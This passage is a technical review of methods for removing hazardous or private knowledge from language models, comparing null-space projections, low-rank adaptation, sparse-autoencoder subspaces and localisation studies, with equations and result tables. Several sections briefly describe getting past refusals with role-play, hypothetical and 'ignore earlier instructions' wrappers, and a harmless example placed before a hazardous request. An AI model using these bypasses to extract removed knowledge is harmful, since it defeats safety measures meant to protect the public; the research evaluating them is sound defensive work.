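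A baseline trained to give fixed refusals wasn't clearly better. It answered one question with "I'm sorry sorry sorry" and invented a prize in response to another. The researchers acknowledge that several of UUE's answers are incomplete or incoherent and that the examples don't establish the quality of its responses. Neither the overlap scores nor multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP would detect such flaws, since a garbled answer has little overlap with the correct one and a multiple-choice test requires no writing.

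## NSRU: low-rank training confined to the null space

UUE computes its edit in a single step and doesn't prescribe what the model should write afterwards. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) return to gradient training with a prescribed answer. Their method, NSRU (Null-Space Constrained Response-Specified Unlearning), lets the training act only on the part of each activation that lies outside the directions retained text uses most. NSRU changes the four weight matrices of the attention blocks in the last 16 layers, whereas AlphaEdit and UUE edit MLP blocks.

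### LoRA with a filter on its input

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it. For an incoming activation $h$, the new output is

$$Wh + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA\,h$$

The matrix $A$ reduces $h$ to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands them to the length of the output, and $\alpha/r$ is a fixed scale. NSRU uses $r = 64$, so it trains far fewer numbers than $W$ contains. The low rank alone doesn't protect anything, because the addition still applies to every text the model reads.

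NSRU therefore places a projection matrix in front of $A$:

$$W'h = Wh + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA\,P^{\perp}h$$

$P^{\perp}$ removes the part of $h$ that lies in the retain subspace, which the protected directions span. If an activation lies entirely in that subspace, the added term is zero, so the output stays the same. UUE-L, the low-rank variant in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, has the same form.

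This placement also projects the gradient automatically. If $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient for $A$ is

$$\nabla_A \mathcal{L} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}\delta\,(P^{\perp}h)^{\top}$$

Suppose activations have two entries and retained text uses only the first. An activation of $(3, 1)$ then reaches $A$ as $(0, 1)$. The first column of $A$ is always multiplied by zero, so its gradient is zero and training adjusts only the second column.

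With the filter in place from the start, training optimizes only over solutions the constraint allows. A developer could instead train LoRA freely and project the result afterwards, but *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) warns that this often moves the weights to a worse point and weakens the unlearning.

### The 90% rule

To find the protected directions, Ju and colleagues run the retain set through the original model and record one activation per text at each weight matrix they plan to edit. They use the activation at the last token of the prompt for TOFU and at the last token of the whole text for WMDP. These activations form the columns of a matrix, and singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of their squared length, or energy.

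The decomposition is "uncentred", meaning Ju and colleagues don't subtract the average activation first. The weight matrix acts on the full activation, including the average. Subtracting the average could leave its direction unprotected, and the edit could then shift the output for every retained text in the same way.

The method computes at most 128 directions and protects the fewest that hold 90% of the energy among them. With singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ and $K \le 128$ computed directions, the number protected is the smallest $k$ for which

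$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2} \ge 0.9$$

If four directions had energies of 80, 12, 5 and 3, the first would hold 80% of the total and the first two 92%, so NSRU would protect those two and leave the other two open to editing.

NSRU's constraint is much looser than AlphaEdit's eigenvalue threshold. NSRU protects at most 128 of 4,096 directions and leaves about 97% free, including some that ordinary text uses moderately. Its "null space" is only the space perpendicular to the protected directions.

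The protection can also weaken during training. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) points out that a similar projection protects earlier behaviour only to first order and relies on activations stored before later updates. NSRU computes its projections once, from the original model, and changes 16 layers together, so leaks can compound across layers as they do in AlphaEdit.

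### Three losses

For every question in the forget set, NSRU needs the original answer $y^-$ and a safe answer $y^+$, which another language model writes in advance. For example, one TOFU question asks for the profession of the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author. The original answer is that he is a civil engineer. The safe answer first briefly explains that the question asks for personal information about a family, then politely declines and offers to discuss literary themes instead.

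Let $\ell(y\mid x)$ be the average negative log-probability per token that the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. The training minimises

$$\ell(y^+\mid x) \;-\; \lambda_f\,\ell(y^-\mid x) \;+\; \lambda_r\,\ell(y_r\mid x_r)$$

averaged over the data. The first term makes the safe answer more probable, the second makes the original answer less probable, and the third keeps the answers $y_r$ to retained questions $x_r$ probable. On TOFU, Ju and colleagues set $\lambda_f = 1$ and $\lambda_r = 0.5$. On WMDP they used 5 and 3.

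The second term is plain gradient ascent, which has no lower bound. The projection restricts the direction in which this term can move the weights, but not how far. Only the other two terms and the cap of 300 training steps limit the distance.

### Hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B

Ju and colleagues trained one model to forget hazardous biology and another to forget hazardous cybersecurity. They measured overall MMLU accuracy and the average score on benign MMLU subjects close to each target, such as college biology and genetics for biology.

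| Test | Biology: unedited (%) | Biology: NSRU (%) | Cybersecurity: unedited (%) | Cybersecurity: NSRU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 63.6 | 27.3 | 44.7 | 27.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 57.7 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 57.5 |
| MMLU, neighbouring subjects | 64.9 | 63.9 | 55.3 | 52.3 |

NSRU removed about 94% of the model's advantage over guessing in biology and 86% in cybersecurity, and overall MMLU accuracy fell by about one point or less. On the same model, UUE removed less and lost 12 points on MMLU. However, UUE probably had to remove both subjects from a single model, and its MMLU score mainly reflects the subjects closest to them. The fine-tuning baselines in NSRU's own comparison are not very informative, because nearly all of them had lost most of their general knowledge.

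The scores on neighbouring subjects are the most impressive result, because these subjects overlap with hazardous text and should be the hardest to protect. The biology score fell by one point, which suggests that the training separated hazardous biology from benign biology. The cybersecurity score fell by three points, much more than overall MMLU.

A WMDP score near 25% could still have another cause. NSRU trains the model to answer hazardous questions with an explanation and a refusal. If that training also makes the model equally likely to pick any letter from A to D whenever a question looks hazardous, its score will fall to chance regardless of how much hazardous knowledge it retains.

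### What each part contributes

In the ablation, Ju and colleagues removed one part of NSRU at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the TOFU task of forgetting 5% of the authors. Extraction strength is the share of the original answer, counted back from its end, that the model still predicts exactly when given the words before it. The last column measures word overlap with the safe answer.

| Version | Extraction strength | Overlap, retained answers | Model utility | Overlap, safe answers |
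|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.957 | 0.980 | 0.626 | 0.074 |
| Full NSRU | 0.000 | 0.963 | 0.686 | 0.482 |
| Without the projection | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.612 | 0.356 |
| Without the retention loss | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.000 | 0.354 |
| Without the suppression loss | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.627 | 0.872 |
| Without the safe-answer loss | 0.000 | 0.916 | 0.603 | 0.000 |
| Safe answer without its explanation | 0.000 | 0.864 | 0.636 | 0.008 |

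Replacing the projected LoRA with ordinary LoRA lowered utility from 0.686 to 0.612. Overlap on retained answers is a clearer measure of the damage, because full NSRU's utility is higher than the unedited model's. This overlap fell by 0.078 with ordinary LoRA but only 0.017 with the projection, so the projection prevented more than three quarters of the drop. Still, ordinary LoRA with a retention loss preserved most of the retained answers.

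Removing the retention loss did far more harm. Utility fell to zero and overlap on the retained answers fell to 0.297, even though the projection was still in place. Utility is a harmonic mean of nine scores, so one score near zero is enough to bring it down, and the result doesn't mean the model had lost every ability. The collapse probably happened because the constraint is loose. Retained text still has some energy in the free directions, and without the retention loss, the unbounded suppression term can push along those directions until the leak is large. Projection therefore helps, but in NSRU the retention loss does the most to protect ability.

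The suppression loss matters for a different reason. Without it, the model matched the safe answers better than any other version, with an overlap of 0.872, and its retained answers were as good as before editing. Its extraction strength, however, was 0.830, not far below the unedited model's 0.957. Such a model would probably decline a question about the father's profession, but it could often complete the original sentence if given the first words. This is strong evidence for the objection to refusal targets in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* that a model can learn to refuse while still retaining the answer.

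The two goals also compete. When Ju and colleagues raised the weight on suppression, overlap with the safe answers fell from 0.77 to 0.45, while the retained answers hardly changed. Raising the weight on retention improved the retained answers from 0.86 to 0.98 but lowered overlap with the safe answers from 0.52 to 0.38. Varying the rank of the LoRA matrices from 8 to 128 made little difference to retained answers or utility.

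Dropping only the explanation from the safe answer reduced the overlap with the target to 0.008, below the unedited model's 0.074. A fluent refusal should share more words with the target than that, so this version was probably not writing fluent refusals. The version trained without any safe answer probably wasn't either.

NSRU doesn't resemble a model that never saw the forgotten authors, as measured by TOFU's forget quality score. It scored about 0.000001, partly because NSRU trains the model to decline to answer instead of guessing. NPO scored 0.088, but its utility was only 0.096.

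Ju and colleagues ran all of these ablations on data about invented authors and none on WMDP, so the results don't show how much the projection contributed to the low losses in biology and cybersecurity.

### Reformatted, translated and adversarial prompts

To check whether the edit holds beyond the original wording, Ju and colleagues used a test suite called ReLU, which turns TOFU's questions into other formats. For the forgotten authors, the probability of the right word in fill-in-the-blank sentences was about 0.00001, compared with 0.005 for NPO. NSRU also had the lowest score on odd-one-out questions about them (0.21). On multiple-choice questions about the retained authors, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.39 for the next best method. The comparison doesn't include the unedited model, so it is unclear how much retained knowledge NSRU lost in these formats.

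The researchers translated the WMDP questions into Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Accuracy in biology stayed between 24.4% and 24.7%, and accuracy in cybersecurity didn't exceed the English score of 27.2%. They also wrapped the English questions in three kinds of text meant to get around refusals, such as a role-play. Accuracy then reached at most 26.6% in biology and 29.5% in cybersecurity.

The translation results look better than AlphaEdit's, whose edits carried over poorly to distant languages. But Ju and colleagues tested only the edited models, and Zephyr may have known much less in Russian or Chinese to begin with. If so, a score near chance is weak evidence of the edit's effect. The adversarial texts are also a mild test, because they were fixed in advance instead of being optimised against the model. None of the experiments tried to restore the knowledge by further training.

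### Protecting the benign neighbours directly

Ronchetti (2026) argues in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* that a general retain set does not protect the benign questions closest to the hazardous ones. Ronchetti uses the same projected LoRA but computes the projection from benign questions, each written as the harmless counterpart of a hazardous one. The protected space covers every token of these questions, not just the last.

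Protecting such close neighbours still seems to leave room for the edit. In the matrices that Ronchetti edited, in the last quarter of the attention layers, an average of 8% of the directions held 95% of the energy of 100 benign questions. In a separate measurement at other points in the network, the protected share grew with the number of questions, from 4% for 10 questions to 27% for 500.

There was plenty of room, but the edit removed little knowledge:

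| Model | Complies with hazardous requests (%): before | After | WMDP cybersecurity (%): before | After | MMLU (%): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 | 23.3 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 57.1 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 | 3.9 | 49.3 | 48.0 | 73.9 | 72.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 | 99.6 | 42.7 | 42.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 | 66.9 | 38.4 | 28.1 | 52.4 | 32.3 |

After the edit, Qwen refused far more hazardous requests but answered almost as many hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly as before. SmolLM refused almost nothing before or after the edit. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and its MMLU score also fell by 20 points. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mostly steers models towards refusing.

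Several differences could explain the large gap from NSRU's 27.7% in cybersecurity. Ronchetti trains only with a bounded form of gradient ascent on 800 passages, without safe answers or a retention loss, and uses a LoRA rank of 8 instead of 64. The projection is probably not the main obstacle, because Qwen's WMDP score was still 47.3% when Ronchetti trained it without the projection. Granite's result fits NSRU's ablation, in which a projection without a retention loss failed to protect general ability.

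Ronchetti also got past some of the projected model's refusals by putting one harmless question and its answer before each hazardous request. With this prompt, the unedited Qwen complied 37.4% of the time, the model trained with the projection 15.8%, and the model trained without it never. Ronchetti suggests that training without the projection had damaged the model's processing of the harmless example itself.

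Training on hazardous text for 100 steps restored none of the knowledge removed by the projected edit, while the model with the unprojected edit recovered half of what it had lost within 30 steps. But the projected edit had lowered Qwen's score by only 1.2 points, so there was little to recover.

### NSPO: projecting the gradient in reinforcement learning

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use a null-space projection to train models to refuse harmful requests, not to remove knowledge. They aim to reduce the "alignment tax", the general ability that a model loses in safety training.

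Their method, NSPO, builds on a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several answers to each prompt, a safety classifier scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable. GRPO normally adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. NSPO drops this penalty and multiplies the gradient $G$ of each weight matrix by a projection matrix before every step:

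$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,G P$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Niu and colleagues compute $P$ as AlphaEdit does, from 1,000 samples of general questions, mathematics and code, with an eigenvalue threshold of 0.0005. They prove that a small enough projected step never makes the training objective worse, because

$$\langle G,\, GP\rangle = \lVert GP\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

If the whole gradient lies in protected directions, however, the value is zero and the step changes nothing.

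The proof that general ability is preserved covers plain gradient descent. Optimisers common in language-model training, such as Adam, rescale each entry of the gradient separately, which can push the update out of the null space. NSRU avoids this problem because its filter is part of the layer, so $BAP^{\perp}$ satisfies the constraint for any $A$ and $B$.

The first two rows below give the share of harmful requests that the model answered, and the others give accuracy:

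| Test | Llama 3 8B: before (%) | NSPO (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: before (%) | NSPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.5 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 16.8 | 41.9 | 19.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 76.4 | 81.7 | 82.0 |

Both models became safer with almost no loss in these abilities. The largest drop on the seven general tests was about three points, for Llama 3 on following instructions. DPO trained on safety labels did slightly better than NSPO on SORRY-Bench with Llama 3 (14.8%), but it lowered the GSM8K score to 62.6%. NSPO trained on 40% of the safety data that the competing methods used. None of the general tests contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so an increase in needless refusals could have gone unnoticed.

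Niu and colleagues also compared NSPO with GRPO. GRPO without its usual penalty made the models safe but damaged their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but lost much of the safety. This is good evidence that NSPO's projection is a better safeguard than the penalty it replaces.

The choice of samples for the projection mattered surprisingly little. On Qwen, a projection built only from code preserved mathematics as well as one built from mathematics (83.2% and 82.9% on GSM8K). Different kinds of text may share the directions that most need protecting. A hundredfold change in the threshold moved the GSM8K score by about one point. The differences are too small and irregular to establish the trends Niu and colleagues infer, that larger samples protect ability better and looser thresholds favour safety.

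### ReGLU: a starting point and a penalty

*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReGLU, which limits LoRA's effect on retained text without a hard constraint. It chooses the starting point for training, then penalises updates that would affect that text.

For the starting point, ReGLU records each matrix's outputs on both sets and computes their uncentred covariance matrices, $C_F$ for the forget set and $C_R$ for the retain set. It then finds the leading eigenvectors of

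$$(1-\beta)\,C_F - \beta\,C_R$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and one direction has an energy of 10 on forget text and 9 on retain text, while another has 4 and 0. The first scores 0.5 and the second scores 2, so ReGLU ranks the second higher even though it has less energy on forget text. Training starts from $B = Q$ and $A = Q^{\top}W$, where the columns of $Q$ are the chosen eigenvectors. ReGLU subtracts the initial product $BA$ from the frozen weights, so adding the adapter leaves the model's behavior unchanged at the start of training.

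ReGLU's penalty is $\lVert B^{\top}P_B\rVert^2$, where the columns of $P_B$ are the 128 directions that retained outputs use most. It pushes LoRA's changes toward directions that retained outputs rarely use, but retained text still passes through $BA$ and can change the output. NSRU instead filters the input to the addition, so retained text that lies in the protected space has no effect on it. Because ReGLU uses a penalty, some overlap with the retained directions remains. In one test on Llama-2-7B, the penalty reduced the measured overlap from 0.18 to 0.13.

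Xiao and colleagues compared methods in a useful way. They considered only models that kept at least 95% of their original utility, and then asked which had forgotten most. On Zephyr-7B, with gradient difference as the training loss, the WMDP results were:

| Method | Biology (%) | Cybersecurity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 64.7 | 44.5 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 58.0 | 37.3 |
| Starting point only | 54.0 | 25.8 |
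| Penalty only | 44.6 | 36.1 |
| Full ReGLU | 41.8 | 28.4 |

The penalty accounted for most of ReGLU's gain in biology. In cybersecurity, the starting point accounted for all of the gain, and adding the penalty made the result slightly worse. Even with both parts, ReGLU left the model scoring well above chance in biology. NSRU reported much lower biology scores with a similar loss of general knowledge.

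ReGLU did better than UUE on TOFU when removing 1% of the authors. With a bounded loss that lowers the probability of the original word and raises that of the next most likely word, its forget quality was about 0.8 on Phi-1.5 and 0.2 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.054 and 0.027 for UUE. Promoting the next most likely word may leave the model guessing much as one without the knowledge would. At 5% of the authors, ReGLU's forget quality fell to about 0.000004 on both models.

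## SSPU: locating hazardous knowledge with a sparse autoencoder

AlphaEdit, UUE and NSRU take their constraints from ordinary text and let the edit use any directions those constraints leave free. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hazardous text instead. Its method, SSPU (SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning), searches for directions specific to the hazardous topic and is meant to keep the edit within them. This can work only if the topic has its own directions and the method can find them.

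### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

$$z = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero, so only a few entries of $z$ are active for any token. Each entry is called a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it contributes. The SAE is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately with few active features, and many features end up responding to one recognisable subject. The SAE that Wang and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B has about 16,000 features for activations with 2,304 entries. One feature responds to terms about cyber threats, and another to the name "Jones".

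### From features to a weight update

SSPU runs the forget set (cybersecurity texts from the WMDP collection) and the retain set (Wikitext) through the model and the SAE. For each feature $j$, it computes the average squared activation on the forget set, $f_j$, and on the retain set, $r_j$. It keeps the features whose ratio $f_j/r_j$ is above a chosen percentile, and labels the $K$ of these with the highest $f_j$ "relevant". The $K$ features with the lowest $f_j$ among all features are labeled "irrelevant". The ratio filters out features that are common in both sets. For example, a feature with $f_j = 10$ and $r_j = 8$ has a ratio of 1.25, while one with $f_j = 4$ and $r_j = 0.1$ has a ratio of 40.

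A QR decomposition then turns the decoder directions of each group into perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of $U_{\text{rel}}$ and $U_{\text{irr}}$. The training resembles RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. SSPU first projects the random vector $u$ onto the irrelevant subspace:

$$c = \gamma\,\frac{U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top}u}{\lVert U_{\text{irr}}U_{\text{irr}}^{\top}u\rVert}$$

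It then minimises

$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_{\text{orig}}(x_r)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{\delta}\lVert (I - U_{\text{rel}}U_{\text{rel}}^{\top})\,\delta\rVert^2$$

where $x_f$ and $x_r$ are forget and retain texts and each $\delta$ is the change to one weight matrix. The first two terms are RMU's. The third penalises the part of the weight change that lies outside the relevant subspace. SSPU trains only the matrices that expand the activation in the MLP blocks of layers 1 to 3.

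SSPU's method does not ensure that the irrelevant subspace is perpendicular to all the relevant directions, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. The QR step makes directions perpendicular only within each group. On Gemma each group has 1,024 features, and if the two subspaces were unrelated, about 44% of the squared length of $c$ would lie in the relevant one. The target may therefore point partly towards the topic the model is supposed to forget.

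### Directions from the forget topic and from retain text

A null space and SSPU's relevant subspace treat the same direction differently, depending on which texts use it:

| Direction used by | Null space from retain text | SSPU |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous text only | free | free |
| Both | blocked | free if hazardous text uses it much more |
| Retain text only | blocked | penalised |
| Neither sample | free | penalised |

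The last row favours SSPU. AlphaEdit can do its worst damage along directions that the retain sample missed, and SSPU discourages changes there.

The problem is in the second row, because benign computer science shares many features with hazardous cybersecurity, and Wikitext contains too little computer science for the ratio to reveal the overlap. Wang and colleagues list the 20 features that respond most strongly to the forget set. Some are specific, such as a feature for the identifiers of known software weaknesses, but six respond to technology or computing in general, and another responds to national security and government posts. The other thousand or so features that SSPU uses on Gemma respond less strongly to the forget set.

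### Results on WMDP-Cyber

The comparison includes SAE steering, which suppresses a cybersecurity feature while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems. All figures are accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Method | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | unedited | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
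| | Gradient ascent | 29.1 | 50.9 | 46.4 | 0.8 |
| | NPO | 28.2 | 52.4 | 41.6 | 0.8 |
| | RMU | 27.1 | 56.0 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| | SAE steering | 29.9 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | SSPU | 23.9 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | unedited | 46.0 | 68.0 | 62.6 | 77.3 |
| | Gradient ascent | 35.0 | 58.9 | 59.6 | 2.8 |
| | NPO | 34.1 | 59.0 | 52.3 | 2.9 |
| | RMU | 26.2 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 1.2 |
| | SAE steering | 34.6 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
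| | SSPU | 26.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 23.4 |

On Gemma, SSPU brought WMDP-Cyber accuracy down to chance and lost less than two points on each of the other tests. Its lead over RMU is small. RMU was already within about two points of chance, and its average on the three ability tests was 47.6, compared with 48.7 for SSPU. (The paper gives this gain as 2.88%, which its own scores don't reproduce.)

On Llama, SSPU's MMLU score fell by less than six points, but its mathematics score fell from 77% to 23%. An evaluation with MMLU alone would have missed most of the damage. RMU did far worse, though it may have been at a disadvantage, because every method that changes weights edited the same three early layers. Wang and colleagues had tried SAE steering at six of Gemma's 26 layers and chose layer 3, where WMDP-Cyber accuracy dropped most. They chose it without checking how the steering affected other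 abilities, so it may be the layer where interference does the most general harm. UUE's layer tests also found that editing early layers damaged retained answers.

Wang and colleagues also varied the strength of the weight penalty, with $K = 100$:

| $\lambda$ | Gemma: WMDP-Cyber (%) | Gemma: MMLU (%) | Llama: WMDP-Cyber (%) | Llama: MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.96 | 54.84 | 23.16 | 24.15 |
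| 0.0001 | 24.96 | 55.76 | 23.86 | 47.16 |
| 0.001 | 24.96 | 55.76 | 29.34 | 63.62 |
| 0.01 | 25.11 | 55.83 | 41.37 | 65.42 |

On Gemma the penalty hardly matters. Without it, Llama loses all its general knowledge, while a strong penalty preserves that knowledge but also leaves most of the hazardous knowledge. With $\lambda = 0$, SSPU is RMU with a different target, and Llama collapses just as it did with RMU, so the penalty protects the model rather than the choice of target. Any limit on how far the weights move might have a similar effect. The experiment wasn't repeated with random directions, which would have been needed to show that the SAE had found the right ones.

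The SSPU experiments also tested WMDP-Cyber questions wrapped in a role-play, a story, a hypothetical or an order to ignore earlier instructions. Gemma's accuracy on these questions stayed at or below 25% after SSPU. After SAE steering, the rewrites raised it from 30% to between 33% and 42%. As in the NSRU experiments, the rewrites were fixed in advance, and nobody tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the model.

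### Selected features against random directions

Seo and Kim (2026), in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the missing comparison on a related method. Their model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, writes by repeatedly filling in masked words instead of adding one token at a time. At each of three layers they selected 64 SAE features that responded more to cybersecurity text than to Wikipedia text, and trained the model to shrink its activations along those directions. They then did the same with 64 random features and with 64 random directions:

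| Directions suppressed | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.03 | 64.61 |
| Random directions | 32.36 | 62.19 |
| Random SAE features | 30.23 | 61.69 |
| Selected SAE features | 26.82 | 60.34 |

Random directions produced about two thirds of the drop in hazardous knowledge. The selected features lowered it further, but they also lowered MMLU more and removed slightly less hazardous knowledge per point of MMLU lost. At this strength, the model gave empty answers to about 90% of cybersecurity prompts in either case, so much of the apparent forgetting was a loss of the ability to answer.

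The selected features did better in one later run with a newly trained SAE at a single layer, bringing WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 40.2%, against 42.6% for random directions with nearly the same MMLU score. But that was only one training run, and fewer of the model's written answers were valid. Seo and Kim also suppress activations, whereas SSPU redirects them, so their results don't directly refute SSPU. But they show that a fall in WMDP accuracy after editing SAE directions is poor evidence that those directions hold the knowledge.

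A feature may also control the model's output more than its knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its understanding of French intact. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They report in *CRISP* that SAE features can separate a target concept from benign ones coherently enough to suppress the target precisely.

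### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that a fact is best edited where the model stores it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing, the method behind ROME, to measure how much each layer contributed to the answer. They then edited the fact at each of nine layers and compared the editing results with the tracing results.

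Tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet the edits worked. ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, while tracing alone explained 1.6%. Adding tracing to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the edits were slightly less successful on facts that tracing had placed there.

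This is a hard test for tracing because ROME succeeds so often that there was little failure left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and four other goals, including erasing a fact by making the true answer less probable. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it still added almost nothing.

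They suggest that information about a fact builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. That is enough to correct a fact, but it may not be enough for unlearning, because the overridden information may still be in the weights.

### Editing the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the fault lies with tracing rather than with localisation in general. Tracing finds the components that most affect the output, but many of these only extract and format an answer that earlier layers have retrieved. Editing these components blocks one way of expressing the fact but leaves it available through others.

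To find the lookup stage, Guo and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at each layer of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to predict which sport an athlete plays, using 1,567 basketball, baseball and football players. The probes' accuracy rose steeply between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8, so they took the MLP blocks in that range as the lookup stage. They then fine-tuned only those blocks and compared the result with fine-tuning the components that tracing picked, random components of the same total size, or the whole model.

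In one experiment the goal was to forget the sport of every basketball player. The first two columns give accuracy on those players, first with the prompt used in training and then with a four-option question:

| Weights trained | Training prompt (%) | Four-option question (%) | Other athletes (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup stage | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
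| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing. The model trained on the components it identified never gave the right answer to the original prompt but still chose it in 77% of the four-option questions. The lookup edit and training the whole model both carried over to the four-option format. Training the whole model also brought accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The lower score of 11% may mean only that the model had learned to avoid the word "basketball".

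The lookup edit and whole-model training differed more clearly in a second experiment. Guo and colleagues changed the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then tested whether the new answers carried over to four-option questions. They carried over to a meaningful degree only with the lookup edit, which led by more than 40 percentage points.

They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten answers after the lookup edit and up to 63% after edits guided by tracing. But edits to the whole model or to random components came close to the lookup edit, so the experiment is stronger evidence against tracing than for the lookup stage. This was also the only task on which the methods differed in how much was relearned, and on CounterFact no version of the model relearned anything.

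The two papers' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by tracing did no better than training the whole model, and often did worse. With the original prompts, nearly all their edits succeeded wherever they were made, much as in GPT-J. Differences between locations appeared when they changed the question format, retrained the model or probed its activations, none of which Hase and colleagues tested. An edit's location may therefore matter a good deal for making a change last, even if it matters little for changing the answer.

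It is less clear that anyone could find a lookup stage for hazardous knowledge. The probes worked because every athlete played one of three sports. For CounterFact, Guo and colleagues traced the paths from MLP blocks to the components that extract the answer, but this still requires a short correct answer to measure. A question about how to culture a virus has no such answer, and the steps may draw on many separate facts.

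### Models with known storage locations

Later work has mostly found that current methods miss the weights that hold the knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the assumption that finding and modifying specific parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge, and concluded in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that it does not hold. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) identifies vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, whereas directly deleting them removed the knowledge.

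In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain where a fact is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *LACUNA* by adding facts of their own. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of 1,200 invented people in six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the weights in most of the network. Three groups contained the people to forget, and the other three contained the people to retain.

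The researchers then measured how precisely each method's weight changes targeted the forget groups' weights, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, a variant of NPO called SimNPO, scored 0.515. AlphaEdit was no more precise and forgot the least. Stronger settings made it lose the retained details almost as fast as the targeted ones, because the two were similar in form. Simple gradient difference scored 0.915 when the researchers specified which weights to change, and it forgot about as well as SimNPO with less damage to general ability. After further training on other people's details, the model it produced also leaked the fewest forgotten addresses, while models edited with AlphaEdit leaked many.

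The test disadvantages AlphaEdit, which changes whole matrices and could never match a set of randomly scattered single weights. Boglioni and colleagues also caution that ordinary training may not store knowledge in any one place. If so, how well unlearning can work may depend more on the model than on the search for where knowledge is stored. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models that more clearly separated the knowledge to be removed from the knowledge to be kept lost less of the latter.

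## Side effects compared with fine-tuning-based unlearning

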